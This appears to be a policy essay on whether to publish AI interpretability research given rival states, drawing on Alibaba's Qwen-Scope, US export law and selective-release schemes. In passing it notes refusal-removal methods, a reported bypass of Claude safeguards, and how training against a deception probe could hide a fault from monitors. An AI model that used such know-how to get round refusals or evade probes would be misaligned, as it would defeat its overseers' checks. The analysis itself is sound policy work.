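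A harder objection is that a system can be safe for its owner and dangerous to everyone else. In April 2025 Amodei said that people don't use AI in many safety-critical settings partly because it is opaque, so nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. The same must be true of some military uses. Anthropic's May 2026 paper reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models, for uses that include coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. An interpretability tool that made those models dependable would remove one of the better reasons a cautious commander has for not relying on them. Whether this would make the world safer depends on which is the greater danger, a swarm that disobeys its commander or one that obeys him. Both fears are reasonable, and I don't think the available evidence settles the question.

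Censorship is one case of the same problem. According to Anthropic, the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. A developer that can find a model's feature for a forbidden subject and turn it down can censor more precisely than with a list of banned words. It could also look inside a model for political views the model doesn't express, much as safety researchers look for hidden aims.

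For now, a censor probably gains little from this research, because feature-based methods have done worse than prompts and simple classifiers in practical tests, and censors will face the same limits as safety researchers. As the tools improve, they will become more useful to both.

### Whether secrecy would work against a state

Some of MIRI's reasons for secrecy, such as saving time and keeping focus, apply equally whoever is reading. The worry about spillover grows for anyone who cares which country builds advanced AI first, because a mistaken release can't be taken back and would now also help an adversary. It grows much less for MIRI, which expected misaligned AI to cause disaster whoever built it.

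But MIRI's rule only had to keep ideas from people who weren't trying hard to get them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it would be quite challenging, though possible, to protect the most powerful models from theft by states for two years. He thought it would take help from US counterintelligence, and from the models themselves as they became better at computer security. He described Anthropic's security at the time as relatively ordinary for a technology company, and the company planned to add defences against states only for later, more dangerous models.

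Amodei was talking about model weights, which are enormous files. Research ideas are much harder to guard because someone can carry one out of the building in their head, and the Jacobian lens was simple enough for an outsider to rebuild from a description. He also thought that a thief could easily run a stolen model but would have much more trouble using it to develop the next one, partly because its makers had tuned it for their own computers. This problem applies much less to a stolen idea.

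The date model assumed that secrets stay secret. If a rival's spies instead obtain a share *p* of what publishing would have given it, secrecy leaves the leader a margin of 4 − *pr* months, while publishing leaves it 4 + *a* − *r*. Publishing is better whenever *a* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*. With *r* at five months and no theft, outsiders have to bring S forward by more than five months. If spies get 60% of the benefit, more than two months is enough. In the case where outsiders help only a little, publishing leaves a margin of two months, which is worse than the four months under perfect secrecy but better than the one month left when spies get 60% of the benefit.

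Sixty per cent is probably too high for interpretability. Spies have limited time and would rather steal a $100 million training trick than notes on how a small model closes brackets. But if spies wouldn't bother to steal a result, publishing it probably wouldn't help the rival much.

Rivals also find things for themselves. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic had discovered the use of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others". OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and hid most of its reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later, and Amodei judged that it essentially replicated o1. He thought the new kind of training was still cheap enough for several companies to do, and expected this to change as they spent more. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which Amodei declined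 to judge, so R1 may not have been entirely an independent discovery. Still, if a secret lasts only about four months, withholding a paper can't delay rivals much longer than that.

Distillation also makes withholding papers a less effective barrier. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT models, KPBS reports. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right, a rival can copy much of what a model does without reading any research. But the copy is a different network with its own internal workings, so the rival would still need interpretability methods to understand it, and would have to develop them or find them in print.

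Secrecy is most likely to work for discoveries that only a developer with enormous computing power could make. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing, and if so, a rival short of chips will be slow to rediscover them. Most published interpretability research doesn't need that much computing, and students can repeat a good deal of it on small open models. But if a finding appears only inside a company's largest model, a rival can't make the same discovery until it has a comparable model.

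## What rival programs and governments have done with open interpretability research

Chinese researchers began building on the companies' published interpretability work within months. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Two months later *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) introduced 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of the team belonged to Fudan University in Shanghai, and two members also listed an affiliation with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The state supports both institutions, so the project belongs to a rival national program even if that term covers only work that a government already funds.

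### Fudan's autoencoders for Llama

The team trained autoencoders of two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, at four places in each of the model's 32 layers. It took much of the design from American and British work. OpenAI had replaced the usual sparsity penalty with a simpler rule that keeps only the most active features and sets the rest to zero. The Fudan team adopted this rule with a limit of 50 features. It also followed Anthropic's research on Claude 3 Sonnet in changing how the autoencoder ranks features before choosing them.

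He and colleagues also made their own improvements. They began training with a much looser limit on active features and tightened it to 50 over the first tenth of the run, which helped the autoencoder learn. With about 150 active features, the older kind of autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity no better than theirs did with about 50. They checked a sample of features by hand and found no recognisable pattern in about 10%.

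They said they wanted to spare other researchers from training the same tools again. They mentioned safety only briefly, suggesting that features might help with false answers and other unsafe behaviour. The project used Meta's model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of the features, so it depended on American products as well as American papers.

### Alibaba's use of features in training

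Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds widely used open-weight models, was more interested in making models better. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that interpretability should "become a practical interface for controlling, auditing, and improving LLMs". In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud said it could be "one of the core engines driving model evolution".

In spring 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The team cited Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders and Google's Gemma Scope, and used a training adjustment from OpenAI that keeps features from going permanently unused. The work didn't need many chips, because Alibaba trained its autoencoders on half a billion tokens of text, while Google DeepMind had used between 4 and 16 billion for each of its own.

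Alibaba's Qwen models occasionally slip into Chinese in the middle of an answer, nearly the same fault that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6. In one Alibaba experiment, Deng and colleagues looked for features that were much more active on Chinese text than on text in other languages, and found that these features grew stronger in the few tokens before a slip. Subtracting the Chinese feature from the model's activity just before the slip made slips rarer. For this step they cited the 2024 work on the direction that governs refusals, so a method known for removing safeguards also helped reduce a language fault.

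They then built the correction into training, by adding a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, f − α).

Here f is the strength of a Chinese feature on text in some other language, α is its usual strength on that language, and λ sets the weight of the correction. Training therefore penalizes the model whenever the Chinese feature is stronger than usual on, say, English text. The share of answers containing unwanted Chinese fell from 0.96% to 0.66% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.81% to 0.22% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues wrote that general ability stayed the same or improved slightly. That is a generous summary, because when trained on less data the larger model lost about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though it gained about as much on a programming test.

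This is training on interpretability results, which Amodei had warned against. The danger is small with stray Chinese words, since anyone can see them in the answer, but it would be much greater with deception. Deng and colleagues suggest that features might in future serve as warning signs of deception and hidden aims, and also as training signals. A developer that used the same feature for both could no longer rely on it as a warning sign.

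A second experiment tried to stop models from writing the same passage over and over. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers and learns from their scores, but endless repetition is so rare that the model seldom gets a bad score for it. The team amplified the features linked to repetition to make one answer in each group repetitive, so that the model could learn to avoid repetition. Repetition fell much faster than under ordinary training in all three models they tried.

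The team had first tried the opposite, amplifying features to get better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several exact steps, and it risked making the text less fluent. The final method had mixed effects on general tests. The 30-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual set of school maths problems rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning, but its score for following instructions fell slightly.

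These are the kinds of gains that Hobbhahn and Chan expected from tools that speed up experiments. They make a better product, and the maths result is notable, but none of them looks like months of progress towards a dangerous capability. But the models were fairly small, and outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba uses these methods on the models it sells, or whether it found a larger gain and kept it private.

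### Alibaba's safety experiment

The Qwen team also used the tools for safety, relying on a finding of Anthropic's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues had argued that safety training links a model's existing concept of harmful content to refusal, rather than teaching the model to refuse from scratch. Deng and colleagues reasoned that some harmful concepts might never get linked, because the training examples don't cover them.

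They therefore searched for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated. They had a language model write new examples for each feature and kept only those that activated it. Natural sampling failed to activate many of these features, while the new examples activated 99.74% of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the responses.

The test measured how well Qwen3 8B then handled harmful and harmless requests. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is the share of all requests the model handled correctly.

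| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 chosen by feature | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Trained on 8,000 examples, half of them chosen by feature, the model did almost as well overall as it did with 120,000 ordinary ones, which is presumably why Alibaba Cloud claims the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient. But the whole improvement over 8,000 ordinary examples came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model answered slightly more of the harmful ones, 24% against 22%. That trade would suit a company selling a chatbot, but not someone worried about biological weapons.

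Alibaba's engineers used an American safety finding to train for safety, though the result mostly helps usability. They didn't take only the capability half of the research, as critics of publishing fear a rival might. It's unclear whether a Chinese developer would use these tools to find out if its own model is deceiving it. The Qwen team lists that among future uses but hasn't yet reported doing it.

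Censors could also use the same method. Deng and colleagues built a classifier for toxic text from features that toxic examples activate, and it kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the labelled examples. A censor could follow the same steps with examples of political criticism. Alibaba's terms of use forbid using the tools to spread content that violates "socialist core values", as well as violent, pornographic and discriminatory material. None of this is evidence that anyone has built a political filter from Qwen-Scope.

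### What has come back, and what outsiders can't see

Chinese groups have published their tools as openly as American and British companies have. Anyone can browse Alibaba's features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page. Fudan has extended circuit tracing, and its paper *Llama Scope* contributed to a debate among researchers about whether larger autoencoders find new concepts or only combine old ones. *Llama Scope* reports a feature for Brexit in a large autoencoder, where the closest match in the smaller ones was a broad feature for historical movements.

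*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) presents Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope as extensions of the work Google began with Gemma Scope, and adds autoencoders for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

A listing on a website shows only that people could use the Chinese tools, so it is harder to judge how much Western researchers have gained from them. Chinese models have perhaps mattered more. Cammarata's audit of neurons and the laptop version of the Jacobian lens relied partly on Alibaba's models.

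Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether its military or security services use interpretability research. Published papers can't settle the question, because an engineer at a security agency could download Gemma Scope as easily as a student could and would have no reason to announce it. Anthropic reported that the Chinese military buys DeepSeek models, but an army can buy a model without studying its internals. Fudan's and the Shanghai laboratory's links to the state don't settle the question either, since public universities everywhere do research that the military never uses.

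### How the two governments treat the subject

Officials and their advisers in Washington have mostly discussed interpretability as a way to make AI dependable enough to use. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to advance interpretability along with methods for controlling AI systems and hardening them against attack. It argued that AI is hard to rely on in defence when nobody can predict how a particular system will behave.

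The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposed that the U.S. government name interpretability a strategic priority in its research plan and fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. Federal agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and fix weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses. When buying AI, agencies would prefer models that people understand better, for example by counting a system's opacity as part of its cost.

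The fellow starts from a 2021 warning by a national security commission that leaders, operators and Congress will turn away from AI they can't trust. The fellow argues that interpretability would give them justified confidence, so the United States could use powerful AI sooner and more widely than its adversaries. The fellow thanked Sharkey and Bushnaq, among others, for feedback. Bushnaq's involvement is interesting because he thinks the knowledge needed to align a system is largely the knowledge needed to improve it.

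The memo doesn't discuss whether the funded research should be public, which is a serious gap in a plan for national leadership because China could use the results too. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the research agreements would deal with weaknesses in military systems, which agencies would be unlikely to publish. The basic science would probably be open, so any American advantage would have to come from applying it faster. That advantage might not last long, since Alibaba needed only about a year to turn Anthropic's claim about refusals into a training method.

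China's main national guidance on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee issued in September 2024. It lists poor explainability among the risks of AI. Under the framework, developers should keep improving explainability so that people can trace a faulty output to its source and decide who is responsible. Explainability is a wider idea than mechanistic interpretability, and a developer could satisfy much of this with records and documentation. Still, both governments have stated a reason to want models that people can understand.

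### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have also begun talking about AI directly. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed on a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

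According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. As far as press reports show, that is the closest the talks have come to interpretability.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). The most specific result, according to Bessent, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule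 concerns how organisations make decisions, so following it doesn't require looking inside a model.

The incident channel might need interpretability sooner. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, pointed out that if one country's AI agents got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Anthropic's interpretability team already analyzes the company's own incidents. Similar analysis might help a government show that its agents had acted on their own, but only if the other side's scientists understood and trusted the method.

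### Open papers beside closed products

The companies that publish interpretability research openly restrict much else. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to firms more than half owned by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those firms operate. Its two main reasons were that companies under Chinese control can be forced to hand data to the state or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models, for instance by distillation.

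Amodei has been harsher about chips. In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he called the idea "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The government has since moved closer to his view. TVN24 reports that Trump, returning from Shenzhen, suggested that exporting advanced chips had been destructive for the United States and had let other countries catch up.

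As a result, Anthropic won't sell Claude to Alibaba but lets Alibaba's engineers read how Claude handles a refusal, and they have used what they read. None of the three companies appears to have explained publicly why it draws the line there. Anthropic has come closest, since Amodei welcomed the idea of DeepSeek copying its interpretability methods. That shows he wants the research to spread, but not how Anthropic would treat a paper useful for both safety and capability, or whether it considers who will read a paper when reviewing it.

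Anthropic's reasons for restricting sales may suggest an answer. The worry about handing over data doesn't apply to papers, because readers send the publisher no data and use no service that a spy agency could tap. The worry about helping a rival build better models applies less strongly. Someone who distils Claude gets a copy of some of its abilities, while the Qwen team got an idea about refusals and had to do the rest of the work itself. Amodei's argument that a lead depends mainly on chips also justifies restricting hardware more tightly than ideas. But it doesn't explain why interpretability should be freer than other research, since Anthropic keeps its training methods secret on the grounds that ideas matter too.

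## Choices between full publication and secrecy

A company can release its interpretability research selectively, by sharing a result with only some readers, delaying it, or publishing only part of it. Proposals for selective release have mostly focused on the risk from competing developers, and some of the methods work much less well against a reader employed by a state.

### Four audiences

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan listed four ways to share a result, from the smallest readership to the largest:

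- A private document goes to a few people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential. This circle usually leaves out newcomers to the field.
- A post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, is public, but probably has a higher share of readers who care about safety than any other public venue.
- A paper on arXiv, a free online archive, reaches academics, who usually don't count blog posts as research.
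- A paper at a leading conference earns academic reputation and brings a wider and more mixed readership.

They recommended sharing a result with the private circle first if it could greatly advance AI capabilities, and publishing the rest widely. They considered basic insights riskier than detection methods, so a new theory of how models store concepts would start as a private document, while a simple deception detector could go straight to a conference. They advised anyone unsure to ask a more senior researcher, but told beginners not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do great harm.

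The list is a reasonable guide to how many capability researchers will come across a result by chance, but not to what a state program can read, because an engineer whose job is to follow the field can open LessWrong as easily as arXiv. For that reader, the only boundary that matters is between the private document and the three public venues. Ordinary readers can also come across research outside the venue where it was posted. Hobbhahn and Chan mention Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its examples. The research circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

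Publication is also permanent. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined a researcher who posts a basic insight and later hears that a large AI company has used it to strengthen its models. Deleting the post would achieve little, because web archives keep copies and anyone who remembers the method can program it again. A private document can still be published later, so when in doubt it makes sense to share it with a small group first. But safety researchers outside that group can't use the result in the meantime.

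One of the people they consulted, listed only as Richard, thought publishing almost all of this work was straightforwardly good and its risks were far down the list of concerns. He is probably right about routine papers. The schemes matter for the few results that could make a large difference, which are also the results a reviewer is most likely to misjudge.

### Publishing later

Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is the best-known recent example of delaying publication, though it isn't known to have affected an interpretability paper. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing code about two months after the research, but nothing suggests that the delay was a precaution.

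An embargo protects a result only until a rival finds or steals it. If rivals typically need about four months to do so, as DeepSeek seems to have needed for o1, a six-month embargo delays them by four months at most. Outside safety researchers, who have less computing power to rediscover results, may be delayed the full six.

Fast progress makes embargoes less useful. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the one for Claude Mythos 5 in June. A six-month embargo on a finding about Opus 4.6 would have given safety researchers a description of an outdated model. General ideas about how to design models stay useful for longer, and those are what a competitor would want.

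Delaying publication makes more sense when it allows time to fix a problem. Security researchers often give a software maker a few months to repair a flaw before they publish it. A company that found a new way to switch off a model's refusals could likewise warn other developers before publishing. But the developers couldn't repair open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### Publishing less

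Companies already publish findings while withholding some of the material behind them, as Anthropic does by keeping Claude's weights private. Without the weights, a rival state can't examine Claude's internals or run it without safeguards, but outside safety researchers can't either.

Withholding code or trained tools while publishing the method mostly affects readers with little money or skill. Alibaba trained its own autoencoders, and a national program could easily do the same. A graduate student might not be able to, so withholding code or tools would hurt the readers whom supporters of openness most want to attract.

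A company could also publish the fault it found and a test for it, but leave out the mechanism. That withholds more of what a rival could use than explaining the mechanism and leaving out only the idea for a better design. Olsson and colleagues' paper described induction heads without proposing a replacement for attention, and Fu and colleagues still got useful test tasks from it.

### What US export law says about choosing readers

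In the remaining schemes the company picks its readers, and American export law may apply if some of them are foreign. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover software and technology as well as goods. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, technology roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

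Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, a company can export technology by discussing it with a foreign person, in conversation or in writing. If that person is in the United States, the exchange counts as a "deemed export" to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

Published research is generally exempt from US export controls. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online copy of its regulations (eCFR), counts unclassified technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exceptions concern certain encryption software and computer files for making guns. So the rules don't cover an interpretability paper that a company posts online, even if the Chinese military downloads it. They may apply if the company instead emails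 the findings to a colleague in Canada and intends to keep them secret.

US export regulations may not cover some interpretability findings, because those findings might not meet the definition of technology. BIS also says that an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence, depending on how the rules classify it, where it is going and who will use it.

The regulation does let an author send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided that the author intends it to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. Hobbhahn and Chan's private circle is therefore easier to defend legally as a step towards publication than as a permanent arrangement. Anthropic's discussions with Dehaene and Naccache, who work in Paris, preceded a paper that Anthropic published, so the rule seems to protect those discussions.

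A company's own reviews could bring its research under export controls. Results of fundamental research are exempt while the researchers are free to publish them. BIS allows reviews that only protect patents and cause a temporary delay, and reviews in which a sponsor checks that its confidential information hasn't accidentally been included. It doesn't list infohazard reviews, which can stop a paper altogether. Read literally, the regulation could cover a result awaiting such a review until the company lifts the restriction, or indefinitely if the company decides not to publish.

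The government drew a similar line for model weights in January 2025, when BIS announced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the controls would start with models trained using 10²⁶ or more computing operations and would exempt any model whose weights were widely available. The Trump administration didn't enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which took effect on 19 November, as dealing with remote access to advanced chips and with how companies design and make them.

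The law therefore gives open publication an advantage over selective sharing with foreigners. A cautious lawyer might prefer that a company share its results with everyone or with no foreigners, rather than with a few foreigners it trusts. The exemption suits open science, but nobody designed it to separate safe results from dangerous ones.

### A committed network

The fullest version of that middle course is Soares's closed network, whose members would share results freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. If such a network existed for interpretability in 2026, it was not well known. The nearest recent parallel is Anthropic's release of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations only, in April 2026, through a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing (Biswas, *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

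In a reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, Bushnaq wrote that interpretability researchers had little infrastructure for talking across organisations with some trust and security. To build such a network, he suggested vetting and nondisclosure agreements, or at least a custom of agreements that bind people only by honour. He warned that if researchers waited until they had dangerous results, they would have to build all this when they had the least time. Casper added that people who work on risky results should have no stake in the profits, which would rule out many company researchers because they often own shares in their employer.

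A network would keep out a state reader who relies on public sources, but it would give spies a single group to watch. Conjecture's arithmetic suggests that a network of hundreds would probably leak something, but a single leak needn't expose everything, so the network could still be useful afterwards. The promise about capability is harder to enforce. A researcher who learns that part of a model is unnecessary can't forget it when designing the next one, and the other members would have trouble proving where the idea came from.

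Foreign members also raise the question of export controls. Google DeepMind is based in London, and American laboratories employ many foreign nationals. A network that didn't plan to publish couldn't rely on the exemption for published research, so it would need legal advice before its first meeting.

### Governments and safety institutes

A company could instead show a sensitive result to its own government or to a public institute that tests AI. Officials may know more than the company about what a rival program lacks, and they have more experience guarding secrets. Under the export regulation, research that a company voluntarily submits for US government review before publication keeps its exemption if the company releases it in line with the review.

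The recent examples mostly involve access to models. US agencies and the UK's AI institute tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic launched it in June 2026, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. The article doesn't mention any sharing of interpretability findings. METR's access to Anthropic's internal tools comes closer to that kind of sharing, but METR is a nonprofit, not a government body.

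Companies might be reluctant after what happened next to Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

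On 26 June the department exempted "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, in effect creating a small network of its own. It withdrew the order completely on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order concerned models, and it would have been harder to apply to a published paper, because one of its two legal grounds covers only items already subject to the export regulations. But it suggests that a company may lose its product for weeks if its interpretability team finds a weakness in its safeguards and it tells officials in confidence. Anthropic considered the June problem narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A government that wants private warnings would have to promise a more predictable response.

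### Sharing directly with a rival's researchers

A company or government could also share a particular method with a rival's researchers under agreed terms, as the United States did with locks for nuclear weapons. No AI company is publicly known to have done this with unpublished interpretability research in 2025 or 2026. The Straits Times' preview of the November summit mentioned no such exchange between laboratories.

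Such a deal would have to be specific. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the newspaper, said the real questions about the planned channel for AI incidents were whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end. A research exchange would similarly have to specify which test it covers, which institution receives it and whether that institution may pass it to the military. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a grand bargain on AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but a deal over a single test wouldn't require a grand bargain.

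Sending unpublished technology to a Chinese laboratory is an export. But the regulation also exempts technology released to develop a standard or procedures for checking that a product meets it. The participants must intend to publish the standard, and the technology must not be among the more tightly controlled kinds. Chinese and American researchers might be able to develop a test for signs of deception in AI models this way, but the test would end up public.

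### One result, seven ways to release it

Suppose a company finds that its model sometimes stops following a safety instruction given early in a long conversation. Its interpretability team traces the fault to a small group of attention heads that carry the instruction forward and become overloaded as the conversation grows. The team builds a probe that detects when the instruction's signal is weakening. The team also finds that most of the other heads in those layers contribute almost nothing, which suggests a design that does the same work with a sixth less compute, a compute multiplier of 1.2x.

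| Scheme | Domestic safety researcher | Domestic competitor | Rival program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Can test the explanation on open models and improve the probe | Gets the repair and the cheaper design | Gets the same, on the same day |
| Publish everything in six months | Gets nothing until then | Gets nothing until then, unless it finds the result itself | Gets nothing until then, unless it finds or steals the result |
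| Publish the paper without code | Has to rebuild the tools, which may be too costly | Rebuilds them and gets the cheaper design slightly later | Does the same |
| Publish only the fault, the test and the probe | Can look for the fault but can't tell why it happens | Can check its own model, and has a hint of where to look | Has the same test and the same hint |
| Share within a network | Gets everything, if admitted | Its safety team gets everything and promises not to use the cheaper design | Gets nothing without a leak |
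| Tell a safety institute | Gets nothing, unless employed there | May get a warning about the fault | Gets nothing without a leak |
| Give a rival the test and the probe under agreed terms | Gets nothing directly | Gets nothing directly | Can check its own models, without the explanation or the design |

If costs fall at the pace Amodei estimated, a 1.2x multiplier saves less than two months for a rival whose chip supply isn't growing. A domestic competitor's gain doesn't help the rival state, but it adds to the pressure on American companies that might otherwise slow down.

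If the company leaves out the mechanism, safety researchers lose an important way to check repairs. Suppose a developer trained its model against the probe. Outsiders who didn't know why the model forgets would struggle to tell whether the developer had repaired the fault or hidden it from the probe. Because withholding the mechanism would achieve so little, full publication looks reasonable, provided that outsiders are likely to do useful work with the result.

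The answer changes if the rival would save a lot of time. At the same pace, a 10x multiplier would save it about twenty months, which could be more than the entire lead from chip controls. The company would then do better to publish only the test and the probe, and to show the mechanism to a safety institute.

When the interpretability team finishes its study, though, nobody has built the more efficient design, so nobody knows how much it would save. The company could spend a month or two trying it on small models before deciding whether to publish. The advantages of many promising ideas would shrink in the trial, as H3's did once the researchers added two attention layers to the older design. But if the idea worked, the company would have a product improvement that its competitors lacked, and the people deciding whether to publish would have a commercial reason to call it dangerous.
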